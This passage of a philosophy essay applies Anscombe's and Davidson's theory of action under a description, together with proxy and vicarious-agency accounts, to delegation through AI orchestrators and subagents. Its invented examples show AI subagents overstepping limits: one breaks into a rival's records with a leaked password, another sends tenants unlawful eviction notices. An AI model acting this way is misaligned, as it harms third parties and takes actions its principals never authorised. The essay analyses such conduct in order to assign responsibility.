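# Action under a description and which descriptions of a delegated act the principal intends

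## One act and its many descriptions

In the philosophy of action, an act is intentional *under a description* when the person doing it means to do what the description picks out. Almost every act has other true descriptions, and the person may not know them. A man who saws Smith's plank in half, thinking it is his own, intentionally saws a plank but does not intentionally saw Smith's plank. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave this idea its modern form in *Intention* (1957), the starting point for most later philosophy of action.

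Delegation makes the idea harder to apply, since one party describes what is to happen and another does it. A *principal* is the person or organisation that instructs an agent to act on its behalf. The agent may now be an AI system that takes a goal, chooses its own steps towards it, and may pass work on to other agents. An *orchestrator* is an AI agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. A *subagent* is an AI agent that receives one part of a task from another agent. A *handoff* is the text, either an instruction or a report, that one agent passes to the next. A *delegated act* is anything an agent does in carrying out the principal's instruction. It will have many true descriptions, and the principal will have thought of only some of them. Which of those descriptions does the principal intend? This section begins with one person acting alone, because even then the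 answer is not obvious.

### The plank and the question "Why?"

Anscombe describes a man sawing a plank. The plank is oak and belongs to Smith, so he is also sawing oak and sawing Smith's property, and he is making the saw squeak and covering the floor with sawdust. He may know that he is doing some of these things and not others. Anscombe accepts that a man who is unaware of the squeak has noticed one part of what he is doing and missed another. That explanation does not work for Smith's plank, because sawing Smith's plank is the same activity as sawing the plank. Carrigan (2023), in *Anscombe on the descriptions under which actions are performed*, reproduces her conclusion that a man who knows he is doing X does not necessarily know he is doing everything else that his doing X also is. To say that a man knows he is doing X is therefore to give one description under which he knows what he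 is doing.

Anscombe moves from knowledge to intention by proposing that intentional actions are the ones to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, separates three things people can want when they ask it. If they are told that the cafeteria has french fries today, they may want evidence (there was a sign). If they are told that the lights went out, they want a cause (a fuse blew). If they are told that a man walked out of a lecture and back to his office, they want the man's reason (he needed more coffee), and only this request for a reason marks an intentional action.

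Anscombe could not define her sense of the question "Why?" as the one that asks for a reason for acting, because she was trying to explain what a reason for acting is. Nor could she reliably tell causes from reasons by whether they happened before the act. Someone who knocks a cup off a table because a face at the window made him jump and someone who kills a man because that man killed his father both cite an earlier event, but the first event is a mere cause and the second is a reason. She therefore explains the sense through the ways a person can reject the question.

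The plainest way to reject the question "Why?" is to answer "I was not aware I was doing that." A man who doesn't know that the plank he is sawing is Smith's can truthfully say this when asked why he is sawing Smith's plank, because he has no reason for his act under that description. But the question of why he is sawing the plank still applies. Anscombe warns that the answer may be a lie, and that in some cases it is unbelievable. If the man said he had no idea he was sawing a plank, you would start to wonder whether he knew the word "plank".

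A person can also reject the question when the movement was involuntary, or when he learned what he was doing only by noticing it. Michael Thompson's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states this last condition by ruling out knowledge "by observation". Answering "No particular reason" does not reject the question, because the person accepts that he acted intentionally and reports that he had no further purpose.

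### The man at the pump

Most of the theory rests on an example in §§23–26 of *Intention*. *Anscombe's Intention*, a God and the Good Life teaching essay by Julia French, Paul Blaschko and Justin Christy, reprints its opening. A man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Somebody else has contaminated the source with a slow poison that nobody will detect until it is too late for a cure. The house is occupied by party chiefs and their families; the chiefs control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner expects that once the occupants are dead, some good men will take power and govern well. He has told the man at the pump all of this, including that the water is poisoned.

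As the man works the pump, his muscles contract and his nerve fibres generate various substances. His moving arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and from one spot the shadow makes it look as if a face were peering out. The pump clicks in a rhythm. In a loose sense, any true sentence with the man as its subject answers the question "What is he doing?" Asking "Why?" narrows these answers to the ones that describe what he is doing intentionally, and also puts them in order.

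| | What he is doing | Why he is doing it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Moving his arm up and down | To operate the pump |
| B | Operating the pump | To replenish the water supply |
| C | Replenishing the water supply | To poison the inhabitants |
| D | Poisoning the inhabitants | To get good men into power |

Each answer to the question "Why?" supplies the next description, producing a series in which the man does each thing in order to do the next. Anscombe calls this the A–D order, though *means-end order* is a handier name. Any later description gives an intention with which he does what any earlier one describes, so he moves his arm with the intention of poisoning the household as well as with the intention of working the pump. These are all descriptions of a single action, since he poisons the household by pumping and not by doing something else afterwards.

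Thompson points out that someone working out what to do starts from the end and reasons down to the means, while the "Why?" questions lead in the opposite order, from the means back up to the end. When giving an instruction, a principal tends to name something near the top of this order, and whoever takes the job fills in the rest.

The man's own understanding of how one step brings about the next holds the series together. *The Intention of Intention* (Millgram, 2026) compares the descriptions to Russian dolls, each action inside a larger one, and takes from Anscombe a case in which the nesting fails. A man cannot be going upstairs to get his camera if he knows that the camera is in the basement. But his beliefs need not be true. Someone ignorant enough might accept that a dignified official could call off an eclipse, and act on that belief.

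The series of descriptions also ends somewhere. On Millgram's reading, the last description of what the man at the pump is doing is "bringing about a change of regime". He hopes the country will be well governed afterwards, but he has no real idea how the change of regime would lead to that, so "ushering in utopia" does not describe what he is doing.

Some series of descriptions, unlike the one in the poisoning example, don't depend on later events. In a later example of Anscombe's, quoted by Millgram, someone puts ink on paper, and in doing so writes, signs his name, joins a petition to the governor, takes part in a campaign to have people tortured under interrogation, keeps a promise, and stays out of trouble with the conspirators who extracted the promise. All of these descriptions are true as he signs. They get wider by including more of the circumstances, and the worst comes in the middle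 of the series, with quite ordinary ones before and after it.

Other true descriptions never enter the order. Rachael Wiseman, in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, sorts them by what the man knows. He knows that he is clicking out a rhythm but not that he is generating substances in his nerve fibres, and he foresees that he will earn some money but not that some third person will come into a legacy. French, Blaschko and Christy have him unaware of the rhythm. The story can be told either way, and the rhythm stays outside the order unless he is beating time for a purpose. Evidently, a description can be known or foreseen without being intended. Anscombe's variant, in which a hired pumper knows of the poison and says he was only doing his job, is a hard case for that distinction.

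### Swapping one true description for another

Thompson uses the Greek story of Oedipus to show what happens when someone replaces one true description with another. Oedipus strikes a stranger on the road, and the stranger is his father, so it follows that Oedipus struck his father. The inference is invalid if "intentionally" is added to both the first premise and the conclusion, because Oedipus intentionally struck the stranger but did not intentionally strike his father.

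Logicians call a sentence *opaque* if this substitution can fail in it. Sentences about belief are also opaque, since a person may believe something of the man on the road and not believe it of his father. In an example from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but does not intentionally kill Polonius, who is the man behind the curtain. The substitution can also fail without mistaken identity. Millgram imagines a cook who chops vegetables on a board that still has soap on it. The cook is chopping vegetables and getting soap in the salad, but he intends only to chop vegetables.

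An act is intentional relative to a description. If a man strikes a stranger without knowing that the stranger is his father, striking the stranger and striking his father are the same act, but it is intentional only under the first description. This would be a contradiction if "intentional" named a property that the act has by itself. But it is relative, in the way that a town can lie north of one city and south of another. Anscombe's formula, in §47, is that the term relates to a form of description of events. Speaks borrows her contrasting example of a sad face, whose sadness does not depend on how the face is described.

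None of this settles what a person is responsible for. Speaks considers a professor who tells a student that his comment is the stupidest he has ever heard, without realising that this is rude. Speaks suspects that people want to call the rudeness intentional mainly because they want to blame the professor, and he suggests that they could instead blame him for not knowing something he should have known. That seems right. A person can be at fault for not knowing that a description applies to his act without having intended the act under that description.

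### Davidson's criterion

Anscombe's question was when an act is intentional. Davidson, in his essay "Agency" (1971), asked a wider one: which events in a person's life are things he does, and which merely happen to him? Spilling coffee can be either. A man who tips out his cup in the belief that it holds tea has spilled the coffee, and the spilling is his act even though he never meant to spill coffee. If his neighbour jogs his hand, it is not his act. The difference, Davidson thought, is that the man who tips the cup is at any rate doing something intentionally, namely emptying it. Hence the criterion:

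*A person is the agent of an event if and only if there is at least one description of what he did under which he did it intentionally.*

An event is a person's act if it is intentional under at least one description, and it remains his act however anyone describes it. In Davidson's example, a naval officer fires a torpedo at a ship that he takes to be the *Tirpitz* and sinks the *Bismarck*. Sinking the *Bismarck* is his act, though he did not do it intentionally under that description. Whether something is a person's act is therefore a separate question from what he meant by it. Davidson could also explain why mistakes count as actions, because someone who misinterprets an order is still interpreting it and means to get it right.

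*Anscombe's Critique of Chisholm's Theory of Agency* (Bayne, 2007) quotes Anscombe's later worry about the criterion, which concerns a man who crosses a room and trips over the edge of the carpet. If every part of his intentional progress across the room is intentional under that description, then the trip looks like an action too, and surely it isn't one. Davidson had an answer in the essay itself. The man's intentional movement caused him to trip, so he tripped himself, and that is an action of his, though not an intentional one. His tripping is a different event, which the action caused. This reply works if we can distinguish what a person does from what it leads to, and in the carpet case most people can. Still, Anscombe's example shows that the criterion depends on some way of deciding what belongs to the intended action, and it doesn't supply one.

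Davidson and Anscombe also disagreed about whether someone acting intentionally must know what he is doing. Davidson describes a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once and cannot tell whether the bottom sheet is taking the ink. If it is, he is intentionally making ten copies without knowing that he is. On Anscombe's test, he ought to be able to say what he is doing without looking. Speaks adds that people deceive themselves about their reasons, and that a dizzy man can know without observation both that he is falling and why, even though he is not falling on purpose. He concludes that her test fails as a definition of intentional action. He keeps a weaker claim, in a version taken from Kieran Setiya, that anyone who acts intentionally does *something* in the belief that he is doing it. But that is too weak to determine which descriptions of an act are intentional.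 A man who flips a light switch, and so alerts a burglar he knows nothing about, satisfies it because he believes he is flipping the switch, but he does not alert the burglar intentionally.

The question "Why?" is still the best way to sort descriptions, provided one remembers that the carbon copyist doubts he will succeed yet knows what he is trying to do. A principal who is unsure whether an agent will manage the job is in much the same position, and could hardly cite that doubt as grounds for saying "I was not aware I was doing that."

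### The accordion effect

Many descriptions of an act come from its results. A man moves his finger, which flicks a switch, which turns on a light, which alerts a prowler outside. So he flicked the switch, turned on the light and alerted the prowler. In "Action and Responsibility" (1965), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg called this the *accordion effect*, because a speaker can squeeze the description of an act down to the finger movement or stretch it to include the movement's results. In his own example, the same act can be described as turning a key, opening a door, startling Smith or killing Smith.

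Davidson took this over with two restrictions. First, the agent must have some intention at the start. If an officer presses a button to have a steward bring him tea, and the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, the officer sank the *Bismarck*. If a wave throws him against the button, the ship still sinks, but he did not sink it. Second, the effect applies only to agents. People attribute the result to the agent but not to much of the equipment in between. If Jones swings a bat that hits a ball, and the ball breaks a window, people say that Jones broke the window, or that the ball did, but not that the bat did.

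The accordion effect does not show which descriptions of an act the agent intended. The man at the switch meant to turn on the light and never thought about prowlers, but "he alerted the prowler" is as true of him as "he turned on the light".

When a causal chain runs through fingers, switches or torpedoes, we can attribute the result to the person who started it. That inference becomes doubtful when the chain includes a second agent with intentions of his own, and every delegated act includes at least one. In a footnote, Davidson supposes that Jones intentionally causes Smith to shoot Clifford dead, and that Smith does so intentionally. Davidson says we will not conclude that Jones shot Clifford, but that "we may or may not say" that Jones killed him.

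### One act or several

Anscombe and Davidson hold that when the man moves his arm, pumps, replenishes the supply and poisons the household, he does one thing, which has four descriptions. Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), held that he performs four acts, and worked out the ways in which one act can generate another. Goldman was attacking the view that if a person does F by doing G, then her doing F and her doing G are the same act. Philosophers call this view the *identity thesis*.

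Davidson uses the example of a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear to argue that moving her hand and killing him are one act. If the killing were a further act, caused by her hand movement, the queen would have caused herself to kill the king, presumably by moving her hand. But that movement was already enough to cause his death, and she had nothing more to do once the poison was poured.

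Those who count these as separate acts can point to the word "by". The queen killed the king by moving her hand, but she did not move her hand by killing the king. If the two were one act, it would be odd for the relation to run in only one direction. Timing is also a problem, as Anscombe herself saw in §24. The man pumps this morning and the household dies much later, so it is unclear when he poisons them. Davidson replies to this sort of objection that a description of an act may mention a later death without the act lasting until then. That is defensible, but it implies that the queen had killed the king while he was still alive.

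Anscombe returned to the matter in "Under a Description" (1979) but declined to argue in these terms. Wiseman reports her saying there that to call one action the bearer of many descriptions "isn't a philosophical thesis at all". She had always balked when asked what sort of entity has the descriptions. On Wiseman's account, Anscombe never held the identity thesis, which is a claim about which entities are the same. She was describing an order that is there whenever people act with intentions. If Wiseman is right, Goldman was attacking a theory that one of its two supposed authors did not hold.

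Philosophers therefore don't need to agree on how to count acts before asking which descriptions of a delegated act the principal intends. Someone who counts one act will say that the principal intended it under description D but not under description E. Someone who counts several will say that the principal intended act D but not act E, although whoever did D thereby did E. The same facts make both statements true.

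Anscombe came to the subject through the case of a principal. In May 1956 she opposed Oxford's plan to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, because she held him guilty of mass murder. A college official replied that nobody could hold a man responsible just because "his signature is at the foot of the order", a remark she thought did not deserve scrutiny. The following February another Oxford philosopher, P. H. Nowell-Smith, asked in print whether Truman's act was signing an order, killing people in Japan, or saving lives. According to Wiseman, Anscombe was giving the lectures that became *Intention* that same term. Her charge against Truman was that he had chosen the deaths as a means to his end. On her account, he signed the order to have people killed, and had them killed to make Japan surrender. That charge does not depend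 on whether Nowell-Smith's list named three acts or one.

Counting acts matters more when several parties share the work. If an orchestrator has one subagent collect addresses and another write to them, the collecting and the writing are two acts however acts are counted, and each has its own descriptions. A principal may then be ignorant in either of the two ways Anscombe distinguished in her example of a man sawing a plank. He may not know that part of the work is happening, as the man may not know that his saw is squeaking. Or he may know about that part but not know some description of it, as the man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is Smith's. Truman was ignorant of very little, but he did not drop the bombs himself, and neither way of counting acts makes the crew's act his.

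## When an agent's act is also the principal's act

A principal who gives an instruction has certainly done that much. It is less clear whether he also does what the agent then does, and people ordinarily say that he does in some cases but not in others. Ludwig (2017) notes in *Proxy Agency* that if a man gives someone power of attorney to sign the papers for the sale of his house, the man sells the house even though the other person signs. But a man doesn't butter his bread by having someone else butter it.

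Suppose the owner of a furniture shop tells an orchestrator to recover the shop's unpaid bills. The orchestrator has one subagent find the debtors' current addresses and another write to them. The first subagent cannot trace a few of the debtors, so it gets into a rival shop's customer records with a password that somebody left on a public website. Philosophers and lawyers have several ways of deciding whether the owner has written to his debtors and whether he has broken into his rival's records, and they agree more about the letters than about the break-in.

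### The agent as a tool

The simplest answer is that the orchestrator and its subagents are equipment. By the accordion effect, the owner's act can then be described in terms of the results they produce, as it can when someone uses a switch or a torpedo. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) defends a view of this kind. It describes so-called agentic systems as language models inside software that prompts them repeatedly, stores memory and lets them use other programs. It argues that these systems look goal-directed because human designers supplied the prompts, the constraints and the means of evaluation, and that a coherent run of actions should not be treated as evidence of goals inside the system. On this view, the only agency involved is human agency that people have delegated, and responsibility stays with people.

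If the subagent is a tool, the owner wrote to his debtors, much as he would have done with a mail-merge program, and he also broke into his rival's records. Davidson's officer likewise sinks the *Bismarck* when he presses a button to order tea and fires a torpedo instead, and the accordion effect does not require people to foresee what their equipment will do. The owner did not intend the break-in, and calling the subagent a tool does not imply that he did.

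A more serious difficulty is deciding whose tool the agent is. The company that built it also started something intentionally, so attributing an act to "the human side" doesn't identify whose act it is. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) imagines a woman, Jacinta, going to the supermarket in a self-driving car. The car takes a tree-lined street to avoid a traffic jam, and the trees' striped shadows delay its sensors when a child runs out. It alerts Jacinta to take over, but she has too little time, and the car hits the child. Jacinta chose the destination but not the route. Porter traces responsibility for such harms both to users who delegate to the system, like Jacinta, and to the people who design, constrain and approve it.

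Porter also thinks that autonomous systems are like tools in some respects and like intelligent agents in others. They can operate without direct human intervention, continuous oversight or explicit instructions. The subagent that finds addresses has this independence, and it chose a route that the owner never described. Someone who calls it a tool has to treat that choice as part of the tool's operation. This may be right, but the accordion effect cannot establish it. Extending a description through a chain becomes doubtful once a second agent enters the chain, so anyone who extends it through the subagent must already have decided that the subagent is not an agent.

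### A free agent in between

If the chain instead includes a second agent who acts freely, Anglo-American criminal law applies the *autonomy doctrine*. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another’s Free Intentional Action*, takes his statement of it from the legal scholar Glanville Williams. Whoever starts a dangerous or criminal plan will often be responsible for what happens if nobody else intervenes. But responsibility shifts to a later actor who is sane, is old enough to answer for his acts, acts with full knowledge, and is under no threat or other pressure created by the first person. The later act breaks the "moral connection" between the first person's act and the harm.

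Blomberg tests the doctrine with characters loosely based on the television series *The Wire*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved, but Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer knows the truth and tells Omar, expecting him to take revenge. Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so. Blomberg knows of no legal system that would hold Stringer liable.

The result changes if Stringer deceives Omar with fabricated evidence. An American court could then convict Stringer of instigating murder. A German court could convict both men as perpetrators of the same murder, under a doctrine called "the perpetrator behind the perpetrator". The German doctrine would also cover a gang leader who simply orders a subordinate to kill. So the law releases the person who prompts another's free choice without ordering it or lying to bring it about. A principal is seldom in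 that position, because a principal gives instructions.

The requirement of full knowledge narrows the doctrine further. Suppose the subagent that writes the letters receives a list of names, and the handoff omits that some of these people have already paid. The subagent has the information that it is asking people for money but not that it is asking people who owe nothing, so whether it has full knowledge depends on how its act is described. If the owner hired a person to send the same letters from the same list, that person would be equally ignorant, and his innocent act would hardly replace the owner's. If the handoffs in a decomposition chain leave out the facts that make an act harmful, the autonomy doctrine gives the principal little help, even if every subagent is as free as Omar.

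### Acting through a proxy

Ludwig's theory of *proxy agency* explains how one person's act can count as another's. In his simplest case, a group chooses a spokesperson and gives her a message to deliver. When she reads it out, the group has announced something, which it would not have done if an audience member had read out the same words.

The difference lies in what Ludwig, following the philosopher John Searle, calls a *status function*, which a thing can perform only because the people dealing with it accept that it has that function. A $20 bill and the king in a game of chess both have status functions. A *status role* is a status function that an agent has and performs by acting intentionally, as a judge or an employee does. The group gives the spokesperson her role by authorising her, she accepts it, and the audience recognises that she is speaking in it. Her words then have the status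 of an announcement by the group. Ludwig calls the group's members *constitutive* agents of the announcement as well as causal ones, because their authorisation is part of what makes it an announcement.

Most proxies have more freedom than a mouthpiece, and Ludwig holds that the principal intends what such a proxy does under some descriptions but not others. If an investor gives someone power of attorney to manage his money as she thinks best, he counts as buying and selling whatever she buys and sells for him. He intentionally handles his investments through her, but he does not intentionally buy the particular stocks she picks. Similarly, if a club leaves hiring to its president and the president hires John Smith, the club has hired him. The members intended to hire staff, but not John Smith in particular.

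Proxies can also appoint further proxies. Citizens authorise a legislature, which can delegate decisions to its committees. Ludwig accepts that each link takes the citizens further, causally, from the final act, and that they do not do most of it intentionally under the descriptions their proxies have in mind. He still counts them as constitutive agents of it, however long the chain, because every later appointment rests on their original authorisation. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, adds that the principal can use the terms of the authorisation to limit the rule that "the proxy of my proxy is my own proxy".

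Garcia-Godinez analyses a proxy action as two events, the principal's authorisation and the proxy's execution. The principal is the author of the whole action if the proxy stays within the power the principal transferred, but may be its author only under a general description. For example, a company might tell its spokesperson to announce a new policy without choosing the words. If she uses derogatory language, the company has still announced a new policy, but it may not be the author of that specific announcement.

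The shop owner has therefore written to his debtors, provided the subagent can hold the role of proxy. A demand for payment counts as the shop's because the people who receive it accept that others can speak for a business. On this theory the break-in is not the owner's act. Getting into someone's records does not depend on anyone recognising the intruder's role, and the owner could not have authorised it, since a principal cannot transfer a right he does not have.

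By the same reasoning, Garcia-Godinez argues that a man who orders Brian to kill Scott has killed Scott by proxy only in a loose sense. An anonymous reviewer suggested that a mafia boss can authorise a hitman. Garcia-Godinez replies that such an authorisation has no force outside the gang, just as a player who buys a country in a board game has no claim to it afterwards. This reply works within his theory, which covers only legitimate authorisation. But this limit means proxy agency cannot be a general test of whether a delegated act is the principal's. It explains sales and announcements well, but does not cover the crimes for which people most want to know whose act it was.

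### Acting on a demand

Lusson (2021), in *Vicarious Actions and Social Teleology*, gives an account that covers the many people who act for others without holding a recognised role. People describe acts by their purposes and explain them by reasons, and Lusson holds that these purposes and reasons sometimes belong to someone other than the doer. He calls such an act *vicarious*. It requires that somebody makes a demand, that the doer acts in response to it, and that the person making the demand has *practical confidence*, which means she knows the demand is likely to succeed.

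Lusson claims that an act can have a point its doer does not know. For example, two smugglers are in a car, and one of them has heard of a police checkpoint ahead. She tells the driver to take the next turning, and he turns without asking why. If someone asks him why he is turning, he can say only that his partner told him to. She could add that the turn is meant to avoid the checkpoint, which he does not know. Her demand connects his act to her means-end order, in which she tells him to turn so that the car will turn, and wants the car to turn so that they will miss the police.

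This is compatible with Anscombe's view that a person does not act intentionally under a description he is unaware of. The driver turns intentionally but does not intentionally avoid the police. "Avoiding the police" still truly describes what he is doing and gives the purpose of the turn, but only his partner has that purpose.

The demand distinguishes vicarious action from manipulation. Suppose someone orders Victoria back to the office and tricks Mary into returning. Both women may do exactly what the planner intended, and the planner may have been equally sure of each, but only Victoria is responding to a demand, so only her return is vicarious. The requirement of practical confidence excludes a different case. If a passer-by shouts at a stranger to jump into the river and, to everyone's surprise, the stranger jumps, the passer-by's wishes don't explain what the jump was for.

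Under Lusson's conditions, sending the letters counts as the shop owner's act, and no status role is required. The conditions also make a stronger case than proxy agency does for attributing the break-in to him, because the subagent entered the rival's records to find addresses, which was part of what the owner's demand required. The act is a response to that demand when described as finding the debtors' addresses, but it seems not to be one when described as breaking into a rival's records, since nobody demanded a break-in. If so, whether an act is vicarious also depends on how it is described.

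The chain raises a further problem, because the subagent responded to the orchestrator and the owner may not know that subagents exist. Similarly, a general who orders a trench does not know which private will dig it, but she can be confident that the order will reach someone, and it is natural to say that the purpose of the digging is hers. The owner likewise needs only to be confident that the instruction will reach some agent.

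Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, ties the two parties even more closely. On his view, a directive communicates an intention, and the person who complies typically adopts it without deliberating independently. In his example, a colleague phones and asks him to find a document in their shared office. She sends him to the filing cabinet, then to the bookshelf, then to her desk, where he finds it. She does the deliberating, and Story concludes that someone in his position functions as an extension of the director's agency. That is plausible when the director supplies every step, but the shop owner supplied only a goal and had no part in the most important step, going into the rival's records.

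### Responsibility through another's free act

Mary's case shows that whether an act is vicarious does not determine who is to blame, since the person who tricked her may be as much at fault as someone who gave an order. Blomberg argues that a person can be responsible for what results from someone else's free act, whether they prompted it with an order, a lie or the truth.

He compares two ways Stringer might bring about Mouzone's death. In one, Stringer tells Omar the truth, knowing that there is a 0.8 probability that Mouzone will die as a result. In the other, Stringer himself aims a handgun at Mouzone, knowing that pulling the trigger has a 0.8 probability of killing him. Mouzone dies in both cases, as Stringer intended.

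Strictly, Stringer has direct control only over his decisions and the movements of his body. He is responsible for these, on Blomberg's account, if he acts freely, knows what he is doing and its moral significance, can understand moral feelings such as guilt, and did not get his motives through manipulation that bypassed his reasoning. He can meet these conditions when he moves his lips as well as when he bends his finger. Blomberg then adapts a principle from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio to carry responsibility from the movement to its result:

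*If a person is responsible for doing A, and A causes an outcome C, and he intended and foresaw that A would or probably would cause C in roughly the way it did, then he is responsible for C and for bringing C about.*

A parallel principle applies to blame. Both principles apply whether the cause runs through a bullet or a person, so Stringer is as blameworthy for the killing when he informs Omar as when he shoots. Unlike the gun, Omar is also fully to blame.

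Blomberg assumes without argument that people can be responsible for results that depend partly on luck. Rejecting this assumption would also free the gunman from responsibility for the death, since a bird might have flown into the bullet's path. He would then be responsible only for moving his finger.

Some philosophers object that nothing can cause a free act, so Stringer cannot have caused Omar's. Blomberg replies that this would make even asking for directions hard to understand. An act can be up to someone and still have a cause that he could have blocked. For example, if Stringer had poisoned Mouzone's food and Omar held the antidote, it would have been up to Omar whether the poisoning caused a death.

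On a subtler objection, Stringer is responsible for the outcome that Omar killed Mouzone, but only in the second-class way that a drunk driver is responsible for the people he runs over. Blomberg thinks this misidentifies why the driver's responsibility is second-class. The driver is less to blame because he was reckless, and he would not be less to blame if he had got drunk in order to drive out of control and kill pedestrians. Stringer is like the driver who gets drunk in order to kill, because he intended the killing from the start.

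The most important objection for delegation concerns control. Fred Dretske and Marius Usher hold that an agent's intention must cause the result *insensitively*, meaning that it would still have caused it if circumstances had been somewhat different. Unlike a bullet in flight, Omar might have turned back if he had seen a police car outside Mouzone's house. Blomberg points out that some people are very dependable, and that agreements and chains of command normally make them more so. He also denies that insensitivity is necessary. Someone who kills with a machine in which a hundred things must go right is still responsible for the death if he foresaw that it would work. Insensitivity matters because it usually makes results easier to foresee.

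Blomberg argues against the autonomy doctrine by comparing a case where Stringer tells Omar the truth with one where he deceives him. Stringer might foresee the killing equally well in both cases, so it is hard to see why he should be morally responsible only if he lies. To think that Omar's full blame leaves none for Stringer is to assume that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide between them. The doctrine may still be good legal policy, because courts have limited means of finding out what someone like Stringer foresaw.

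The symmetry is hard to fault, but it concerns responsibility, not authorship. Blomberg leaves open whether Stringer *killed* Mouzone, because the verb may not apply when a second agent carries out the act, although people do say that Stalin killed Trotsky when Ramón Mercader used the ice axe. A principal is also fully to blame only for what he intended or foresaw. If Omar is especially brutal and Stringer had no reason to expect it, Stringer is not to blame for the brutality. So the shop owner is responsible for the letters. He neither intended nor foresaw the break-in, so he could be responsible for it only through recklessness or negligence, which Blomberg thinks can make a person blameworthy to a lesser degree.

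### Whether the subagent needs intentions

Blomberg's principles apply whether or not the intermediary has intentions, but proxy agency, vicarious action and the autonomy doctrine all require an intermediary that acts. Philosophers disagree about whether agents built on language models meet that requirement.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of what things are like and desires as representations of a state to be achieved, and finds good reasons to think that many AI systems have both. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about language agents, which store their representations in ordinary language. Jerry Fodor held that we think in an inner language, and for these agents that language is English. Someone who thinks that beliefs require an internal organisation like the human one could still deny that these systems have beliefs. Goldstein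 and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also ask about intentions, and examine the models' internal representations and dispositions to act.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a probabilistic mapping from inputs to outputs fully describes what a language model does. The outputs vary because software samples from the probabilities, which Keshet does not count as choice. Keshet also argues that the model does not own its outputs as commitments and that reasons do not guide them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds no strong evidence of genuine agency. It grants that a model's words may refer to things in the world, but argues that this would not show that the model uses them intentionally.

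Much of the favourable case concerns beliefs and desires, but an intention is more than either. The philosopher Michael Bratman describes it as a state that commits an agent to a future action. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses this account to derive properties to look for in a state inside a model that is writing code: the state forms before the action begins, guides the same action in different environments, and lasts while the model carries it out. Finding such a state would count against the claim that models have nothing like intentions, but it would not answer Keshet's argument, which is about moral responsibility. A dog that fetches a stick has a goal, but nobody holds it to a commitment, and Garcia-Godinez denies that a dog can be its owner's proxy.

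If the sceptics are right that the shop's subagents have no intentions, the autonomy doctrine cannot release the owner, because no responsible actor has replaced him. The accordion effect still extends his action to include what the subagents bring about, and they correspond to the handgun in Blomberg's comparison. Denying that AI agents have intentions therefore makes it harder for a principal to disown what they do.

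The software is not a proxy, because a proxy has to accept the role. The law has a similar requirement. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that a legal agent agrees to act under the principal's control, which software does not do. But Ludwig's theory allows another explanation of the letters. A royal seal has a status function but no intentions, and people who receive a sealed letter treat it as the king's. A shop and its customers could treat messages from its software the same way. The owner would then be using a device whose output counts as his word, and would not need a proxy.

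Vicarious action is also ruled out, because a subagent without intentions does not act in response to anything. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* argues that speech acts require communicative intentions, which language models cannot have. If that is right, the orchestrator cannot make a demand of a subagent, and the only demand in the chain is the owner's. The handoff would transmit that demand as a printed work order does, except that the owner did not write the handoff and may never read it.

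## Listing the descriptions of a delegated act

To find out which descriptions of a subagent's act the principal intended, we first have to write the descriptions down, whether or not the subagent has intentions. The case below is invented.

### The forty flats

A woman manages 40 flats, and 12 of her tenants are in arrears. She tells an orchestrator to cut that number to 8 by 31 March. The orchestrator divides the work among three subagents. The first extracts the payment records. The second ranks the 12 tenants by how likely each is to leave if warned. The third uses a mail function, a program that sends whatever letter it receives, to tell the top five that they must leave within 14 days. Under local law, only a court can make a tenant leave, and no court has ordered this. Four of the five leave before 31 March, so 8 tenants remain in arrears. All four receive disability benefit, but none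 of the agents had this information.

A first list of what the third subagent did might run:

- calling a mail function five times
- writing to five tenants
- warning tenants in arrears
- giving notice without a court order
- driving four disabled tenants from their homes
- cutting arrears from 12 to 8

The manager's instruction contained only the last of these.

### Describing before judging

An entry on the list names what an agent did and leaves open whether anyone is to blame for it, though some entries sound like accusations. The philosophers H. L. A. Hart and A. I. Melden held that a sentence of the form "A did X" ascribes responsibility and does not describe anything. If they were right, nobody could draw up the list without passing judgment. Miller (1975) replies in *Intentions and Consequences* that "responsible" has two senses. A man who walks to the kitchen is responsible for the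 walk as its author, but there is nothing to praise or blame him for. And people could hold Richard Nixon answerable for the Watergate break-in although he was not there.

In practice it is harder to keep listing the descriptions separate from judging the action. Knobe, in *Action trees and moral judgment*, reports experiments that appear to show that moral judgments can alter how people represent an action's structure. Someone already angry about the disabled tenants may be too quick to count their removal among the aims of the scheme, and someone who likes the manager may forget to list it. Writing the list first doesn't prevent this, but it helps to note beside each entry the fact that makes it true, so that somebody else can check it.

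The wording of a description matters too. Miller quotes the British philosopher J. L. Austin, who asked whether we should say that a man took a woman's money or that he robbed her. The tenants will certainly use the harsh description, "driving tenants from their homes", while the manager might prefer "causing tenants to leave by telling them they had to". Both belong on the list if both are true.

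### Four ways to extend the list

So far the list includes only the descriptions that came to mind. Goldman's four ways in which one act can *generate* another give a method for finding missing ones, however one counts acts. Löbner's *Cascades* (2018) sets out Goldman's definitions.

In *causal generation*, an act has an effect, and the further act consists in bringing that effect about. For example, someone turns on a light by flipping a switch. The third subagent's calls to the mail function cause letters to reach the tenants, so it writes to them. Its notice causes four tenants to leave, so it drives them from their homes. The tenants' own decisions come between the notice and their leaving, but they made those decisions after being told that they had no choice. Each new entry on the list has to be an act, and "the tenants left" is an event, so the entry should say that the subagent caused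 them to leave.

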